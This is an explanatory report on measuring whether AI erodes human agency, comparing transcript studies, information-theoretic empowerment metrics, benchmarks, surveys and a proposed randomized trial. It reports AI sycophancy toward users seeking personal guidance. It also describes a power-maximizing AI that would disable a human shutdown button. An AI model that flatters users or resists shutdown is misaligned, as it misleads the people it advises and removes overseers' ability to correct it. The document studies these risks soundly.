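A more basic problem is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Suppose a man starts a new conversation every evening and asks one sensible question, such as which job to apply for or how to answer his sister. Claude gives him good advice, and the researchers rate every conversation none or mild. Three years later he may be unable to make such decisions alone, but the study would have counted almost nothing. Or he may still be able to make them and just enjoy a second opinion. The researchers couldn't tell which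 was true from the transcripts.

Some people do describe relying on AI this broadly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on chatbots reported using them for decisions about work and health, as well as everyday choices such as where to eat. Some also used chatbots to calm themselves down. Their accounts can't show how common this is, but the pattern they describe would be easy to miss if each chat were read separately.

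*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish how a system behaves, how people use it and what happens to them. Knowing that a user accepted advice isn't enough to judge her agency, and an automated label can't stand in for a diagnosis. Following people for longer would help, but researchers would also need to control how people used AI to establish the cause. For example, people who used the chatbot more in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial had worse outcomes, but an updated report found no significant effects of the chatbot versions and topics assigned at random.

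### Data from other companies and later models

Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the study with different chatbots. No one seems to have published a replication yet, but some related figures exist.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to Platformer. These figures can't confirm the rates for Claude, because OpenAI used different definitions and counted people instead of conversations. Signs of attachment appeared in only 0.03% of ChatGPT messages, a fifth of the rate among users, so the share of messages can greatly understate the share of people affected.

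A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), supports the finding that personal topics carry more risk. It analyzed a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 6% of those, users asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18%, compared with 9%). Challenging the AI may therefore not protect users' agency, since it may only get them the answer they wanted.

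Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships in which users pushed back. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in difficult tests on relationships. The models also differed in other ways, so the company couldn't say how much the new training had contributed. But the improvement suggests that developers can reduce at least the part of the problem that comes from sycophancy.

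Anthropic also acknowledged that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked instead. About 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of help, such as family, professionals or websites. The others may have had help without mentioning it. The company suggests interviewing people after they receive advice to learn more about what they did with it.

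Outside researchers have much less data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat, which has just over a million transcripts, as the largest public set of natural conversations with AI. Researchers could try Sharma and colleagues' rating instructions on it, but the conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They would reveal little about how people use current chatbots.

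## How could the loss be measured across a population?

Chat records show what people ask of AI, but not what they could do without it, or whether anything in their society changes when they want it to. To find that out, researchers can calculate how much control people have, test AI models, question and observe people, or track whole economies and governments. Each method can miss either declawing or wireheading, so researchers have to interpret the results together.

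### Control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all open up more options. They treated actions as a message and the later situation as what the receiver gets, and defined empowerment as the most information, in bits, that the actions can carry to that situation. Counting possible actions wouldn't work, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results by chance.

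Suppose a resident can ask the council to turn an empty lot into a park, a playground, a parking lot or a market, and always gets what she asks for. Anyone who sees the lot a year later knows which of the four she chose. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two yes-or-no questions, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Now suppose that half the time the council ignores her and draws one of the four options at random. She gets her choice 62.5% of the time (50% plus a quarter of the other 50%) and each of the other options 12.5% of the time. Someone looking at the lot can no longer be sure what she asked for. The remaining uncertainty is 0.625 × log₂(1/0.625) + 3 × 0.125 × log₂(1/0.125), or about 1.55 bits, which leaves her with about 0.45 bits of empowerment. She has lost more than three quarters of her control, even though she still usually gets what she wants, because some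 of her successes now come from the random draw.

People seem to dislike losing agency. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

Empowerment can't be calculated exactly for a real person, because nobody can list everything a person could do and the probability of every result. It also counts trivial choices in full. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this with an invented example. An assistant gives someone a board of seven switches and blocks all four of the goals she might have. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, and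 she has 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the four goals, and her empowerment is then only 3.7 bits.

### Counting the goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by estimating, for every goal she might have, the chance that she would reach it if she tried. They square each chance, add up the squares and take the logarithm to base 2. Squaring gives less weight to goals she is less sure to reach. Before the logarithm is taken, two goals she is certain to reach add up to 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each add up to only 4 × 0.25 = 1.

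The resident with a reliable council has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power on this measure too. With the half-random council, she has log₂(4 × 0.625²), or about 0.64 bits, roughly what one and a half fully reliable options would give her.

Heitzig and Potham's later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of the formula from basic requirements. For example, adding a goal nobody can reach shouldn't change the score. The measure also allows for human error, so more choice doesn't always mean more power. Suppose a diner picks the dish she wants 60% of the time from a menu of six, but only 28% of the time from a menu of 20. She has about 1.1 bits of power with the short menu and 0.65 with the long one.

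The 2026 paper combines people's scores in a way that gives extra weight to those with the least power. In a simple version, each person contributes 1/2^*p*, where *p* is that person's power in bits, and the group's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. Two people with 2 bits each contribute a quarter each, for a score of 1. If one rises to 10 bits while the other falls to zero, their average power goes up from 2 bits to 5, but the group's score drops to about 0. The score would therefore help detect a society in which AI makes a few people very powerful and everyone else powerless. But anyone using it to track a country would have to adjust for population, because four people with 2 bits each also score 0.

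Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as a goal for AI systems rather than as a statistic, and it has some troubling side effects. They expect that an AI pursuing it would usually disable a button that let people destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. A society that couldn't get rid of its AI might therefore score higher than one that could. The measure also counts help from AI as part of a person's power, so someone who can do nothing alone scores well as long as the AI is helpful. Oberman instead measures what people can still guarantee no matter what an adviser says. For a population, it would make sense to calculate power with and without the AI's help and track the difference.

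### What a wireheaded person would score

A wireheaded person could get a perfect score on all of these measures. A woman who spends every spare hour in an AI-made world could still learn the cello or run for the school board, and would be as likely to succeed as ever if she tried. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the original measure, defines it in terms of potential influence, so her score doesn't drop if she never uses hers.

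Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave people's actual goals out of their score, because goals change and are hard to infer. As a result, an AI can't raise the score by making people easier to satisfy, but the score also won't fall when people stop wanting things.

Another problem with Klyubin and colleagues' version is that it counts only effects the person perceives. Someone in Nozick's experience machine could score very well, since whatever she did would change what she saw. If a voter helped change a law but never heard about it, that effect would not count.

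Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a calculation that companies could apply to records of how people use a product. It requires only how often users get what they were pursuing and how often they would have got it by chance. For the resident with the half-random council, these are 62.5% and 25%. The formula gives 0.625 × log₂(0.625/0.25) + 0.375 × log₂(0.375/0.75), which is again about 0.45 bits. The result is the minimum amount of information that outcomes provide about what people wanted.

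A score in bits doesn't show whether people get what they ask for. A council that always did something other than what a resident asked would still score about 0.42 bits, because what happened would depend on her request. A company would therefore have to publish its success rate as well, which would require knowing what each user wanted. Even then, if its product had persuaded a user to want something, giving it to her would count as a success.

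### Testing the models instead

Testing how AI models behave is much easier. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six kinds of behavior they think support human agency. One model wrote and vetted the test messages, 500 for each behavior, and another marked the replies by deducting points from ten.

| Behavior | The simulated user | What earns a high score | Average score |
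|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | Helping on the user's terms | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph with one false claim | Pointing out the error | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and says they will act on the answer | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
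| Encourage learning | Wants guidance without being told the answer | Helping the user work it out | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the AI become, for example, a partner or a financial adviser | Declining and explaining the risks | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall, and averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to users, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's), because they tended to steer users with unusual values away from those values.

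More capable models didn't reliably score higher. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All of these models are at least a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

People also disagree about which replies support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. A typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The marking model's score was higher, at 0.58, but that mainly shows that its ratings were close to the average opinion.

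Even a perfect score wouldn't show that users had kept their agency. A chatbot tutor that refuses to give the answer might teach a student to solve the problem, or might send her to another chatbot that gives it. The test also scores a single reply to an invented user, so, like the chat records, it would miss dependence that builds up over many conversations. It can identify chatbot behavior that could reduce agency, but it can't show how many people have lost agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating their test's scores as an objective measure of agency, and call for randomized trials with people.

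### Asking people how much control they have

The World Values Survey, which has surveyed people in dozens of countries since 1981, includes a question about their sense of control. According to EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California, San Diego, interviewers explain that some people feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives, while others feel that what they do has no real effect. They then ask how much control people feel they have over the way their life turns out, from 1 ("no choice at all") to 10 ("a great deal of choice"). IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists the question in UK data from 2022, so some answers exist from about the time ChatGPT appeared.

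The answers partly reflect how happy people are. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* summarizes an analysis of 267,870 people in 74 countries, which found that those who felt more in control were also more satisfied with their lives. Control may make people happier, or happy people may feel more in control. Either way, a contented person who had stopped pursuing her aims might well rate her control at 9.

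Psychologists also measure locus of control, meaning how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or powerful others, determine what happens to them. A person who has lost agency should come to believe, accurately, that outside forces determine more of what happens to them. But American students had already shifted toward that belief between the 1960s and the early 2000s, so a further shift wouldn't by itself point to AI.

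A single survey question about agency can also hide a gain in one kind of agency and a loss in another. Beacock and colleagues interviewed daily chatbot users, who described five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, handling relationships and dealing with institutions. A survey could ask about each one separately, since someone might feel far better at writing emails but no better at getting a landlord to fix the heating.

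Existing trends don't show a worldwide loss. Gallup asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In 2025, a median of 82% of adults across 138 countries said they were, compared with 71% two decades earlier, according to Human Progress's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life*. The figure has been close to 80% since 2017.

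The United States looks worse. Gallup's *Land of the Free?* reports that 72% of Americans were satisfied in 2024, down from an average of 83% between 2007 and 2021. But the sharp fall came in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, so chatbots are very unlikely to have caused it. Gallup links part of the worldwide rise to how people feel about the economy and their own finances, and worries about money could also explain a fall.

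These surveys can't show whether AI is affecting people's agency, because a national average combines people who use AI all day with people who never use it. Comparing the two groups wouldn't be enough either, because people's circumstances affect how they use AI. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains in agency.

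### Watching what people do

Behavior can reveal losses that people don't report. For example, researchers can take AI away for a while and see whether people's skills recover and whether they go back to things they used to do. The ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people, which suggests that they still wanted company. If people had the time and money to resume an old pursuit and still didn't, they may have stopped wanting it.

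Researchers can also count how often people overrule an AI's advice, but they have to count good and bad advice separately. Suppose Ana follows 90% of good advice and 20% of bad advice, while Ben follows 90% of good advice and 80% of bad. If 95% of the advice is good, Ana follows 86.5% of the advice overall and Ben follows 89.5%. These totals are almost the same, but Ben has nearly lost the ability to tell when the AI is wrong. As AI gets better, this difference will become harder to see in ordinary use, so researchers would have to plant some bad advice to find it.

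For advice about what to value, the closest thing to an answer key is what the person said she cared about beforehand.

Later regret is another possible sign. Six months after people make a major decision with advice from AI, researchers could ask them whether they would make it again and whether it felt like their own. They would need to ask the same of people who had consulted a friend or nobody, because people also regret decisions they made without AI. Low regret could mean that the advice was good, or that the person has since dropped the aims it conflicted with.

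The most direct way to detect wireheading is to record what people attempt. A time diary can show how many different things someone does with her free time, and the same mathematics that measures empowerment can express that variety in bits. A woman who divides her evenings equally among four activities scores 2 bits. If she gives 85% of her time to one activity and 5% to each of the others, she scores about 0.85. Unlike the measures of power, this score falls when people stop using their options. But it can also fall for reasons other than wireheading, such as having a baby or discovering a love of pottery.

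### Does society still respond to people?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of whether people as a whole are losing influence. For the US economy, they start with workers' share of national income, which has been about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending, which is about 70% of GDP. They would add AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people create, and how common and deep relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws are, how much AI contributes to policy, courts and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

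These are proposals, not measurements, and most of them would track how much people take part rather than how much influence they have. One can be high while the other is low. Slave economies depended almost entirely on human labor, but that gave the enslaved workers very little say. Pensioners have kept their influence without doing much paid work. The consumer spending figure has a different weakness. It would stay at 70% even if AI assistants chose everything people bought, because the money would still come from people's accounts.

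A better test is whether outcomes change when people's wants change. For policy, researchers can collect opinion polls on many proposed laws and check which proposals pass. If popular proposals pass no more often than unpopular ones, public opinion has little visible effect. In a much disputed 2014 study of 1,779 US policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page controlled for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Their data ended in 2002. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Finding that the public has little influence today wouldn't prove that AI was responsible.

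For markets, researchers could measure how long sellers take to respond when tastes change, such as how long shops take to sell repairable phones after many customers start to want them. Markets respond to money, so researchers would also need to check separately whether they still respond to people who have little of it.

Responsiveness can also be misleadingly high if AI systems persuade people to want whatever the government is about to do. Policy will then match opinion even though opinion didn't shape it. Researchers therefore need to know whether opinion or policy changed first, and where the new opinion came from.

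### Telling the two losses apart

The table lists what each kind of loss should do to the main indicators, and what else could produce the same reading.

| Indicator | Declawing predicts | Wireheading predicts | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated wants that go unmet | More | Fewer | A recession, or rising expectations; for a fall, better services |
| Life satisfaction | Falls, but may recover if people lower their hopes | Rises | Changes in health, income or politics |
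| Felt control over one's life | Falls | Holds steady or rises | Changes in personal finances |
| Attempts to change something | Continue at first, then fall as people give up | Fall | Fewer problems to solve, or an aging population |
| Success rate of attempts | Falls | Little change | People trying harder or easier things |
| Variety of pursuits | Falls because options close | Falls although options stay open | A new baby, a demanding job or a new passion |
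| A period without AI | People still have their old aims but can't achieve them | People could resume old pursuits but don't | Too short a break, or friends who have moved on |
| Effect of opinion on policy | Weakens | May look normal, because people ask for little | Lobbying, political deadlock or court rulings |

No single row is enough to show a loss of agency. Better public services would also leave fewer wants unmet and raise satisfaction, but they wouldn't normally lead people to start fewer things. The strongest sign of wireheading would be higher satisfaction together with fewer attempts and less variety, among people whose options hadn't shrunk. The strongest sign of declawing would be people who keep saying what they want, keep trying to get it, and fail more often than before.

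A declawed population could become hard to distinguish from a wireheaded one over time. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* mentions Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, in which people who can't affect what happens to them may suffer psychologically. In many of Seligman's experiments, the subjects also stopped trying. A declawed population might therefore end up just as passive, with adaptive preferences that make it look content.

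The order of events would help to distinguish declawing from wireheading. Suppose 1,000 people a year appeal against decisions about their welfare benefits, and 400 of them win. If people are being declawed, the number of winners might drop to 50 while 1,000 people still appeal, and only later would most people stop appealing. If they are becoming wireheaded, appeals might fall to 200 while 80 of them, still 40%, succeed. A government that recorded only the number of appeals could mistake the fall in either case for a sign that citizens were happier.

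AI will also make attempts harder to count. If a chatbot can write an appeal in ten seconds, the number of appeals may rise sharply even if people care no more than before. Researchers would have to count the people who wanted something rather than the documents their assistants sent.

### A study that could count against the hypothesis

A convincing study would need to measure people before they start using AI. In rich countries it is too late to do this for most people with ordinary chatbots, but researchers could still study people who have barely used them, or newer products such as personal agents that remember everything and act on their owner's behalf.

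Researchers could recruit such people in many towns and follow all of them for a year before giving anyone access. They would then randomly divide the towns into three equal groups, which would get a free agent in the second, third and fourth years respectively. Comparing towns that have access with those still waiting would separate the agent's effects from those of other events, such as a recession or an election. Giving access to whole towns would also let researchers measure effects on people who don't use AI but whose friends do.

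The study would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,200 people when half of them have access. People in the same town tend to give similar answers, so each additional person from a town adds less information. If the study included 50 people per town, and differences between towns accounted for 2% of the variation in answers, it would need roughly twice as many people, about 6,300 in 127 towns. If 30% dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 9,000.

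Existing projects could provide some of the tools. Our World in Data's *Self-reported freedom* describes the Global Flourishing Study, which aims to survey the same roughly 200,000 people in more than 20 countries every year. That study could supply tested questions and a comparison with other countries, though it doesn't assign AI to anyone. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed AI users three times and lists scales for dependence on AI, reasons for using it, loneliness and impulsivity. Its list has no question about control over one's life, so the new study would have to add one.

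Twice a year, participants would list their aims and report what had become of their earlier ones. They would also keep a time diary for a week and respond to planted bad advice. Once a year, they would go without AI for two weeks. The researchers would also ask a friend or relative about each participant. They would ask participants who had dropped an aim whether they approved of the change, and why.

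Before the study began, the researchers would have to publish the results that would count for and against each hypothesis:

- *Declawing.* People with access would keep their aims but achieve fewer of them than people still waiting.
- *Wireheading.* People with access would be at least as satisfied, but would attempt fewer things and do less varied ones, and wouldn't resume their old pursuits during the breaks from AI.
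- *Neither.* After three years, people with access would attempt as much, succeed as often, lead equally varied lives and reject bad advice as reliably as people still waiting, with estimates precise enough to exclude a decline of more than 0.1 standard deviations.

The third result would be evidence against the claim that such products reduce individual agency, unlike a result that was too uncertain to show a decline.

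Many people in the waiting towns would probably get an AI agent on their own. If 80% of people used one in the towns with access and 40% did in the waiting towns, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations on users would appear as a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two groups of towns. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't fix this, because people who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't. The researchers would also have to warn participants of the risks and stop giving out agents if serious harm appeared.

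This design can't test whether people are losing influence over their country, because all the towns share one government and one economy. Staggering the use of AI inside institutions would come closer. A government that planned to automate benefit decisions could introduce the system in randomly chosen offices first. Independent reviewers, without knowing which offices used AI, would decide which complaints were justified. If justified complaints changed decisions as often in the automated offices as in the others for years, that would be evidence against the fear that automation leaves citizens with no way to object. If they changed decisions less often, the government would find out while most of its offices could still do the work without the system.
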